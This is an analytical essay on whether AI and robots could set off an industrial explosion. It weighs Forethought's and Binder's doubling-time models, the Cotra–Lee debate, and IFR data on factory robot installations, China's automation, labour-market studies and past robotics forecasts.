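- Better planning could bring the average firm up to the level of the best, for about three times.
- People who lose office jobs could move into manual work, for another two times.

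Together these multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

The estimate is probably much too high for output, even if it is reasonable for workers' skill. The best firms have better machines and products as well as better plans, and some of their advantage comes from better workers, which the first factor already includes. A car plant whose presses are busy for most of the day couldn't make ten times as many cars just by giving its workers excellent advice. It would also need more presses and ten times the steel.

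### How long would the first robot doubling take?

For the second stage, Forethought asks how long the robots and factories would take to double in number with today's physical technology but plenty of cheap AI to run them. Its preferred method compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. American manufacturing added 2.6 units of value in 2022 using 5.4 units of physical capital, according to figures that Forethought takes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, doubling the capital would take

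5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought gives both figures in billions of dollars, but they must be trillions. Another estimate from BEA data, described below, puts all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing can't account for only a five-thousandth of that. The error doesn't affect the ratio. Forethought also writes the formula as value added divided by capital, but its calculation correctly divides capital by value added.

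Forethought then adjusts its two-year estimate. The calculation leaves out wages, which now make up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but automated factories could run day and night, which Forethought thinks would more than compensate. Better management by AI might shorten the time by a further factor of two to four. The adjusted estimate is a year or less. A second method, based on how quickly a humanoid robot would earn back its price, also gives about a year.

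The main text therefore gives a first doubling time of about a year, but the appendix concludes with "a few years". The longer figure seems safer, because the shorter one depends on a gain from AI management for which Forethought has no direct evidence. By Forethought's count, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Forethought expects later doublings to be faster, because robots should get cheaper to make as production grows. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. Suppose robots follow the same pattern and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months, which gives 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the number would become infinite in year six, so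 some physical limit must slow the growth before then.

Forethought uses animals to get a rough idea of that limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the same comparison in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), though they add that factories, unlike fruit flies, need planning permission. Fruit flies show that complicated things can copy themselves in days, but a robot economy has to make many different things, including lathes, power stations and computer chips.

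### Binder's model of a whole economy

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to make a better estimate by including everything the factories depend on. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work in the economy and that no other technology improves, then uses government data to calculate how fast such an economy could grow.

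The data comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining used to make aluminium. Other tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

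John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains, the problem is to find the largest factor by which the output of every good can exceed the amount of it that goes in. Suppose an economy has only two goods:

| To make | Steel used up | Machines used up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne of steel | 0.1 tonnes | 0.2 |
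| 1 machine | 0.8 tonnes | 0.1 |

An economy that starts the year with 200 tonnes of steel and 100 machines can make 400 tonnes and 200 machines. Making the steel uses 40 tonnes and 80 machines, and making the machines uses the other 160 tonnes and 20 machines. Both goods double, and no other mix of the two can sustain faster growth. An economy that started with 200 tonnes but only 50 machines would have to make more machines first.

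### The one-industry version

Binder solves this problem for hundreds of goods at once, but a single-industry version shows what determines the result. The industry produces *Y* units a year. For each unit it makes, it uses up *a* units of its own product as materials and energy. It needs *b* units of capital (buildings, machines and robots) for each unit of yearly output, so its total capital is *bY*. A share *d* of that capital wears out every year.

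After the industry has paid for its materials, *Y* − *aY* is left. Replacing worn-out capital takes *dbY*. If nobody consumes anything, the rest becomes new capital:

new capital per year = (1 − *a* − *db*) *Y*

Dividing this by the existing capital, *bY*, gives the growth rate:

*g* = (1 − *a*) / *b* − *d*

The doubling time is about 0.69/*g* years. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.08, *g* is 0.42 and the industry doubles in 20 months. If the industry ran the same machines for longer and got twice as much out of them, *b* would fall to 0.5 and the doubling time to nine months. If people instead consumed half of what is left after repairs and replacements, *g* would halve and the doubling time would rise to 40 months.

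The first term, (1 − *a*)/*b*, is the value added each year per unit of capital. With Forethought's manufacturing figures, it is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48. Subtracting 0.08 for wear leaves 0.40, which gives a doubling time of about 21 months. This is slightly shorter than Forethought's 25 months because new machines help build others before the first doubling is complete.

Wages don't appear in the formula because robots do all the work. That is the main difference from today's economy, where building factories so quickly would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

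### What Binder finds

Using the 2017 tables for 402 American industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical account, shows how much each assumption matters. These are the doubling times in months that its growth rates imply. Each row adds a difficulty to the row above:

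| | Plants run as they do now | Plants run as in a wartime emergency | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Paying for robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier minerals and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks a robot economy would fall somewhere between the last two columns. His results are similar for other rich countries. They also roughly agree with *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which uses a much simpler model and finds that automation, without any other technical progress, could produce growth above 30% a year, enough to double output in about two and a half years.

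The top row also gives a reason to doubt Forethought's tenfold gain from AI-directed workers, because it implies that running plants nonstop would only slightly more than double the output of their present machines.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5% of output today to about 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Making robots would account for only 1.4%, because in Binder's central case a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people.

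This low price matters more than Binder's essay suggests. In his technical account, with plants on an emergency footing, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and the computing they need cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extraordinary, but the essay says that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would have no significant effect on it. Digit 5, at $200,000, already costs nearly seven times Binder's figure.

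### The first few years

A country can't reach these speeds straight away, because it starts with too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest transition from today's American economy that doesn't lower living standards. In this calculation, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities take about four years to double, because they are already a large industry and need a lot of capital to expand. The next doubling takes about two more years.

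What the country ultimately wants to produce hardly matters. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* summarises what economists call turnpike theorems, which show that the best long-run plans stay close to von Neumann's path for most of the way. A country that wants as many houses as possible in 20 years should spend most of that time building factories, much as a driver on a long trip takes the motorway even if it isn't the most direct route.

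With plants running round the clock, Binder's model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. He checks this against Denain and Rivière's study of factories and component suppliers, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). By his account, they consider 5–15 million humanoids a year plausible in 2030 if demand suddenly jumps. In *AI 2027*, production is already within this range at the end of 2028, at 12 million robots a year.

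Binder's timeline starts when AI can do all human work, and he writes that nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050.

### Can AI that does remote work also run robots?

Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote jobs include animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects will move.

A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. Operating a robot from another room is a remote job, so AI that can do every remote job should be able to do anything with a robot that a skilled human operator can. GPT-6 Astra successfully controlled simulated robot arms without extra training, which suggests that skills learned elsewhere are already transferring to robot control.

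But a skilled operator controlling one of today's robots still does worse than a person doing the task in person. In the EgoHumanoid experiments, people took about 1.6 times as long to demonstrate a task by teleoperation as with their own bodies, so an AI that only matched those operators would work at about 64% of human speed.

Doing "every remote job" is also a demanding condition. AI might automate coding and research years before it can control machinery in real time, because physical tasks like catching a falling box don't allow time to stop and think, as programming does. The first half of the AI-led sequence could then happen on schedule and the second half much later.

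### Is hardware the limit?

Binder thinks robot bodies are already good enough. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories could also mount tools directly on robot arms instead of making robots hold tools designed for people.

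In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, debates this point with Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind *Understanding AI*. Cotra agrees with Binder that robots mainly lack good enough brains. Lee thinks that robots' hands are far inferior to ours and that robots break down too often. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

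Lee's and Binder's views on robot hands are closer than they first appear. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. Binder's argument about tools is much the same.

Durability is a more serious problem, though how serious depends on the robots' price. Robots take up 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If they lasted a year instead of the five to ten years typical of equipment, that share would roughly double. If they lasted a month, it would rise to about a fifth. At $30,000 per robot, an economy could therefore afford to replace its robots every year but not every month. At ten times that price, even yearly replacement would be a heavy burden.

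### What if people still have to do some of the work?

Suppose AI and robots can do 19 tasks out of 20, and each task takes the same amount of labour. Binder points out that the people who used to do the other 19 could all move to the last one. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. In general, if people still have to supply a share *h* of the labour, output can grow by a factor of 1/*h*:

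| Share of labour still human | Growth before workers run short | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |

By the time a machine economy had grown 20-fold, Binder expects that somebody would have automated the last task as well.

Lee objects that the remaining work is scattered. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be at the mine to do the other 1%, and that person can't spend the rest of the day working at a chip factory in Taiwan. If a mine that used to employ ten people still needs one of them on site, *h* is 10% there, even if that person is busy for only an hour a week. Growth would stop at ten times instead of a hundred unless remote control could spread one person's time over many sites.

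Raising output to ten times today's level would still be an industrial revolution. But Binder's argument also depends on displaced workers being willing and able to do the remaining jobs. An accountant could learn in a day to carry parts to a machine, but might need years to learn how to repair it. Jones and Tonetti's model of automation has a similar limit, since total production stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited.

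### Construction and supply chains

Binder's calculations suggest that construction time would limit growth less than one might expect. Most large factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Because builders use materials gradually, the average material sits unused for only about half the construction time. If plants ran on an emergency footing and everyone reinvested everything, Binder calculates that the economy would double in about 18 months, even with average waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment.

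The delays matter more at the start. Binder finds that with a one-year delay and a 30% savings rate, the first doubling of energy output takes almost seven years.

Adoption could take longer than construction. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose small robots deliver lunch along pavements. They already worked well when he visited six years ago, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but that still hasn't happened. Binder answers that slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but can't prevent one, and that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new kind of vehicle. This is a fair reply about whether an explosion happens, but it helps *AI 2027* less, because a six-year delay would be longer than the whole scenario.

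Minerals seem unlikely to be a major obstacle. Binder estimates that mining copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne if the economy were ten times larger, but aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Energy would slow growth more. Building up four times today's capital would use up most of the world's oil, and using solar power and batteries raises the doubling time in his model from 11 months to about 18. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the model's four hours of battery storage are far too little for reliable electricity. Binder agreed, so the doubling time with solar would be longer still.

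Another reader suggested that advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck, because chip plants are complicated and take a long time to equip. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital the economy needs, so the economy could start building extra plants early to allow for the delay. The reader wasn't convinced that money could speed up such a complex industry. Binder admitted that he hadn't studied it in detail and that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This is a weakness of the method, because a table that records the dollar value of semiconductor equipment can't show that only one or two companies know how to make it.

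### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan have what economists call tacit knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this work while the experts are still there, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first reply is enough to answer Lee's example, because the experts don't disappear in an industrial explosion. Also, once an AI system has learned the right settings, copies of it could work in every plant with the same machine, whereas a Taiwanese engineer can move to only one new plant.

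The learning itself could still be slow, because an experiment on a chip production line can't finish faster than the line runs, however fast the AI thinks. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand itself without any people within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. Binder's scenario doesn't require AI to be this self-sufficient, because people could go on helping.

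### Would governments allow it?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, which introduces an interview with Binder, describes restraint as unstable for this reason. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage and could win the industrial race even if they lost the race to general AI.

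Another of Binder's readers asked who would want to buy so many goods. Consumers might not, and an economy that served only them could grow much more slowly. The fast growth Binder describes requires the owners of the machines to keep choosing to build more factories rather than live more comfortably. Governments in an arms race probably would. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also rely on an arms race, which persuades both governments in *AI 2027* to create the special zones.

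Binder's claim that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" is much more plausible once such an economy is mature than when it is just starting. In his account of the transition, machine tools are scarce and investors outbid one another for them. A country that welcomed the robots but had no machine-tool or chip industry would have to import the equipment for its first factories, and the few countries that make it could refuse to sell. Governments would therefore have the most control in the first few years, before the new factories could supply themselves.

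## How fast are factories being automated, and is that ahead of the AI-led scenarios?

Factories had about five million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. This is far more than the AI-led scenarios require at this stage. But the total takes eight years to double, while in those scenarios it doubles every year or so once AI takes over the planning. Almost all of the latest rise in sales came from China.

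### Five million robots

The standard figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body whose members include robot makers. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 installations in 2025. Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) gives the total as 603,000.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
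|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | 603,000 | +11% |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. The world total for 2024 was 542,076, according to IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), and China installed 295,000 of those. The rest of the world therefore installed about 247,000 robots in 2024 and 249,000 in 2025, a rise of less than 1%. Growth in the United States, India and other countries barely offset declines in Japan and Europe.

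If the number of robots in use keeps growing by 9% a year, it will double in

ln 2 / ln 1.09 ≈ 8 years

Annual installations have grown at about the same rate over the past decade, from 254,000 in 2015. IFR expects slightly slower growth from now on, with 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. This works out at

(806 / 655)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 7% a year

At that rate, installations would take ten years to double.

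### What IFR counts

Under the rules in *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), an industrial robot must move in at least three directions, and its owner must be able to reprogram it and adapt it to a different job. This excludes a computer-controlled lathe, however little help it needs. It also excludes equipment built only to load such a lathe, machines that place components on circuit boards, and automated storage systems. Wheeled robots that carry goods around a factory count as service robots. If one has an arm, IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot.

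Process plants hardly appear in the figures either. An oil refinery or a paper mill can run with very few people and no robot arms, because pumps, valves and control software do the work. Robot counts therefore understate how automated factories are, and they miss almost all the automation in some of the most automated ones.

IFR's statistics include a few machines outside factories, such as industrial robot arms that serve drinks or assist in surgery. Some suppliers also report robots when they ship them, so a year's total may include some that are still in a warehouse.

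The five million figure is an estimate, because nobody counts how many robots are still working. Except in Japan, IFR assumes that every robot lasts exactly 12 years, so it adds up the last 12 years of installations. Müller writes that the true average may be closer to 15 years, but that the cheap robots now entering the market may last less than five. If installations had grown by a steady 9% a year, a 15-year life would make the stock about 13% larger, and a five-year life would make it 46% smaller. The stock would grow by 9% a year in either case, so the doubling time is more reliable than the total.

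### Why does China install so many?

Three industries account for the entire 2025 increase in China's robot installations. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics companies installed 96,400 robots, up 16%, car makers 78,900, up 38%, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, up 44%. These increases add up to about 59,000, which matches the rise in the national total, so the other industries combined did not grow. Installations in food and drink fell by 37% after rising by 86% the year before, and those in textiles fell by 92%, according to Popa. Automation in China is growing more in industries where it was already common than in new ones.

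China's government has promoted robots for over a decade. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (2026), by Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes support for both robot makers and buyers. It cites a Reuters report of more than $20 billion in subsidies to the robotics industry in late 2024 and early 2025. In 2014, the city of Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of locally made robots.

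But Grant-Chapman and colleagues think commercial reasons matter even more. China's makers of motors, sensors and batteries are close to its robot makers, and the materials for a robot arm cost less than half what they do in the United States. Its factories also make huge numbers of identical products, which spreads the cost of a robot over more units. Wages are rising and the workforce is ageing. Chinese companies now supply 55% of the robots installed in the country, up from about a quarter a decade ago.

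Replacing a worker with a robot saves more money where wages are higher, so higher-wage countries would be expected to install more robots. CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild* says that China installs over 12 times as many robots as its wages would predict, while the United States installs only about two-thirds of the number its own wages would predict.

The "12 times" figure for China may be much too high, because it depends on an uncertain count of factory workers. Grant-Chapman and colleagues give both 166 and 470 robots per 10,000 workers in China, which can't both be right for the same workforce. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number of robots in Chinese factories at around two million, which implies about 120 million workers at the first rate and 43 million at the second. If the comparison with wages used the smaller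 workforce, correcting it to the larger one would reduce "12 times" to about four.

Calculated with the larger workforce, China's robot density is still well below the leaders'. South Korea has 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, and Western Europe has 267, according to IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026). China therefore has room for many more robots, and IFR expects the Chinese robot market to grow by 5–10% a year until 2029.

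Subsidies may also distort the statistics. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese companies have an incentive to exaggerate their robot purchases to claim more subsidy money. IFR gets its data from suppliers and trade associations instead of buyers, which should reduce this distortion, but young robot companies have their own reasons to overstate sales.

### Smart factories and dark factories

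In a smart factory, sensors on the machines send data to software that plans production, checks quality or predicts breakdowns. A dark factory needs so few people that it could, in theory, run with the lights off. Both kinds of factory can operate without robots that learn.

China's industry ministry said in 2025 that the country had more than 30,000 "basic-level" smart factories, about 1,200 advanced ones and 230 at the "excellence" level. It said production efficiency at those 230 had risen by about 22% on average. The ministry awards these grades itself, and they don't show how many people a factory still employs.

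In *Manufacturing's Missing Revolution*, Wang explains why smart factories spread slowly in the United States. A factory that wants software to predict when a robot arm will break down has to buy sensors, a network, networking equipment, security software and cloud computing from different companies, then pay another to make them work together. It also needs records of past breakdowns, which many factories keep on paper, if they keep them at all. The savings from one project may not cover these costs.

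China's government addressed the coordination problem in a 2017 plan for a common system of identifying equipment, which would let software match a sensor reading to the right arm on the right robot. The plan also aimed to have 300,000 companies using industrial internet platforms by 2020. Wang, who has worked on strategy for technology companies in this field, concludes that China now has "legions" of dark factories, but gives no count.

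One of the best-known dark factories is the Chang'an car plant in Chongqing, which opened in 2024. Grant-Chapman and colleagues report that it has over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and assembles a car every 60 seconds, at 20% lower cost than traditional methods.

Conventional car plants with thousands of workers also finish about one car a minute, so the speed is less impressive than it sounds. The saving is valuable, but it means only that the same money pays for 25% more cars. The number of workers per car would best show whether the factory is "dark", but Grant-Chapman and colleagues don't give it. They say the plant can "theoretically" operate without human labour, and that even highly automated Chinese factories still need some people.

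### How much of this depends on learned policies?

Probably very little of today's factory automation relies on learned skills. By IFR's definition, an industrial robot's controller follows a task program, a set of instructions for a specific job. Most arms that weld car bodies or stack pallets still replay a taught path or follow a calculated one.

There seems to be no published count of robot arms that run learned policies, but installation dates give an upper limit. The usual approach to learning these policies dates only from RT-2, in July 2023. Factories installed about 1.4 million robots between then and the end of 2025, so at most 28% of the robots now in use run learned policies, unless owners have upgraded older ones.

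The real share must be far smaller. Factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, roughly 1% of the number of ordinary industrial robots that IFR's forecast implies for that period. Some robot arms also use learned policies, but such arms would have to be very common to raise the share much.

Neural networks are more common in robots' vision systems. A network may find a part in a bin, and ordinary software then calculates how to reach it. This gives a factory some of the flexibility of a learned policy while keeping the arm's movements predictable. IFR expects better machine vision and easier programming to bring in new customers, so conventional automation will probably benefit from AI long before robots can do whatever a person can.

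China's lead is also weaker in robot learning. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) describes the Chinese humanoid industry as dependent on the American company Nvidia for AI chips and software, but rapidly switching to local suppliers for other parts.

### What have robots done to productivity and jobs?

Industrial robots have raised productivity modestly. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other causes, they used differences in how much of each industry's work robots could do. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, which would make output per hour about 4% higher after ten years. Total hours worked did not fall significantly, though the share worked by low-skilled people did.

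Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) found clearer harm to workers in *Robots and Jobs*, which compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Local conditions might affect both robot purchases and employment, so they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict which areas would be most affected. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. These estimates imply losses of about the same size as the CSIS article's figure of nearly 400,000 industrial jobs lost to automation over two decades.

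The two studies can both be right, because robots can make goods cheaper for buyers everywhere while the job losses fall on the towns where the factories are. Graetz and Michaels compared whole industries across countries, so they could easily miss a town that had lost its main employer.

In Germany, robots changed which jobs people did more than how many people had jobs. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) found that areas with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in services. Many existing workers stayed with their employers and took on new tasks. CSIS credits this outcome to retraining and cooperation between government, companies and unions. That may be right, but comparing areas within Germany can't establish it, because they all had much the same national institutions.

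Newer evidence from China is less reassuring. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2025) followed Chinese households over several years. Where robot exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), employment was about 7.5% lower and hourly pay about 9% lower. People who kept their jobs worked longer hours. These effects can't be compared directly with the American ones, which are measured per additional robot per thousand workers.

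Smarter software doesn't necessarily bring quick gains either. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021 and found that companies that adopted AI in production became less productive at first, especially older companies. Companies that had adopted it before 2017 and survived went on to grow faster.

Automation so far has not greatly increased output. According to Wang, researchers at the New York Federal Reserve found that productivity in American manufacturing was flat from 2007 to 2022, even though factories were buying robots throughout. But these data reflect older robots and software, so they are a poor guide to how a robot that could do most manual work would affect output or jobs.

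### Which is ahead in robots at work?

Factory automation is far ahead of the AI-led scenarios in the number of robots working today. About 90 industrial robots are in use for every humanoid shipped since the start of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scenarios don't expect many new robots yet. In *AI 2027*, the special zones for robot factories don't open until 2028.

Measured in money, the robot industry looks much smaller. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the yearly value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 per robot. OpenAI alone was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The robot figure understates what factories spend on automation, since they also spend heavily on fixtures, conveyors and engineering to put a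 robot to work, but digital AI was already the larger business.

### Which is ahead in growth?

The number of industrial robots is growing far more slowly than the number of robots does in the AI-led scenarios. To increase the number in use from five million to ten million within a year, manufacturers would have to make more than eight times as many robots as they made in 2025, plus replacements for those that wore out.

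Denain and Rivière estimate that production has been doubling every eight years for robot arms, every ten months for four-legged robots and every six months for humanoids. In the *AI 2027* scenario, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Makers shipped 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. If shipments kept doubling every six months, they would reach a million a month around May 2030. If they doubled every ten months, they would reach it in late 2032.

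Denain and Rivière caution against extending the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because companies buy those for inspection and security work.

Production of ordinary robot arms has grown slowly, but factories might be able to make them faster if demand surged. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Denain and Rivière looked at several such surges and found that sudden demand typically multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened to mature kinds of robot, they calculate that output would double every 10 to 16 months. Applying their multipliers to arms alone gives a doubling time of about 10 to 20 months.

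The number of robot arms may be taking eight years to double mainly because customers don't want more at today's prices and abilities. The AI-led scenarios assume that AI will change this by making robots useful for far more jobs. The growth of factory robots so far strongly suggests that no industrial explosion has begun, but it's only weak evidence that one couldn't begin later.

### Which is improving faster?

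Digital AI was improving faster than factory robots and could complete much longer jobs. One good measure is the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the coding tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR reported in 2025 that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also tracks the horizon for an 80% success rate. During 2025, this horizon grew slightly faster than on a central path that would make *AI 2027* come true. If growth continued on that path, AI would now complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks.

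There is no equivalent measure for robots, but Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes allow a rough comparison. The robots put away about 94% of individual toys. At that rate, they would have about an 80% chance of putting away three or four toys in a row without a mistake, a task a person could do in well under a minute.

Robots that learn are improving quickly from this low starting point. On the RoboDojo simulated tasks, the best model of 2026 succeeds nearly five times as often as π0.5, released in April 2025. This pace can't be compared with a doubling every seven months, because a success rate above 50% can't double.

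The equipment most factories use changes much more slowly. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeats his 2018 observation that widely used robot hands had not improved in 40 years. He adds that suction grippers have since become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles. They work partly because a soft cup adapts to the object's shape, so the robot needs less skill. This is a real advance for factories, but it came from better mechanical design rather than from robots learning to use fingers.

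### Whose forecasts have held up?

IFR's recent forecasts have been the most accurate, though they were also the easiest to make. In September 2025, IFR forecast 575,000 robot installations for that year, and the actual figure was about 5% higher. Forecasts that depended on a breakthrough have been less accurate.

| Forecast | When made | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: a Tesla humanoid prototype in 2022 | August 2021 | Correct. Tesla showed one that September |
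| Musk: high production of Optimus for other companies, he hoped, in 2026 | July 2024 | Wrong. Deliveries are now due around the end of 2027 |
| Musk: several thousand Optimus robots built in 2025 | January 2025 | Almost certainly wrong. Omdia estimates that Tesla shipped a few hundred at most |
| Jensen Huang: humanoids widely used in factories in less than five years | March 2025 | Not due until 2030 |
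| Brooks: no laboratory robot carries a parcel from a van into a house before 2025 | January 2018 | Correct. He knew of none by January 2026 |
| Brooks: no dexterous robot hands generally available before 2030 | January 2018 | Correct so far |
| *AI 2027*: a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | April 2025 | Not due |

Musk has usually been right about what Tesla would try to build but wrong about when it would be useful. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, but that their hands broke and suppliers couldn't keep up. In October, Musk said that Tesla still had to improve the robot's hands, AI and durability, including making sure that it didn't wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

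Tesla has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, designed to build a million robots a year. Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate. His latest estimate is that large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

Even if the design were finished, Tesla would probably run short of parts. Humanoids need high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and that complex hands like Optimus's could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. They think suppliers could expand output tenfold or more by 2030 if demand jumped, so the shortage is more an obstacle to Musk's date than a permanent limit.

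The forecast by Huang, who runs Nvidia, has more than three years left to come true. Manufacturers received about 2,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If that rate doubled every year, it would reach around 50,000 per half-year by mid-2030. That would be far fewer than today's sales of ordinary robot arms, and whether it counted as wide use would depend on how many of the humanoids were doing a full day's work.

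Brooks's record looks excellent partly because of how he words his predictions. In many of them, he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he can be wrong only if progress is fast. He still took a risk by making them in 2018, when many people expected faster progress. He also admits he was too optimistic about the parcel robot, which he had expected to be available to customers in 2028 at the earliest. He now doubts that anyone will deploy one this decade.

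His account of the present is less reliable. On 1 January 2026, he wrote that the humanoids whose makers promise the most had "not demonstrated any practical work". By then, Figure's robots had worked at BMW's plant for 11 months, and Digit was working at Schaeffler's. He also wrote that no robot had shown it could get around a cluttered home and handle a single step. His dates for home robots now look more reasonable than pessimistic. He expected a laboratory demonstration in 2026 at the earliest, and in September of that year Figure's robots did chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, although the published results don't show them climbing steps.

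Other sceptics have misjudged how much investment humanoids would attract. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* says its forecast was right about the product but wrong about the capital. Investment in humanoids roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025, even though few of the robots did paid work.

One forecast of a manufacturing revolution without general AI has also fallen short. In 2015, the consultancy McKinsey predicted that connected sensors and software in factories would create between $1.2 trillion and $3.7 trillion of value a year by 2025. By 2021, it acknowledged that progress was at the low end of its estimates because many companies never got beyond trials. Wang notes that General Electric and Siemens both built software platforms for this market and later scaled back their ambitions.

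Only the digital forecasts in *AI 2027* can be checked so far. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would reach 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5% then and 81% at the end of the year. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted.

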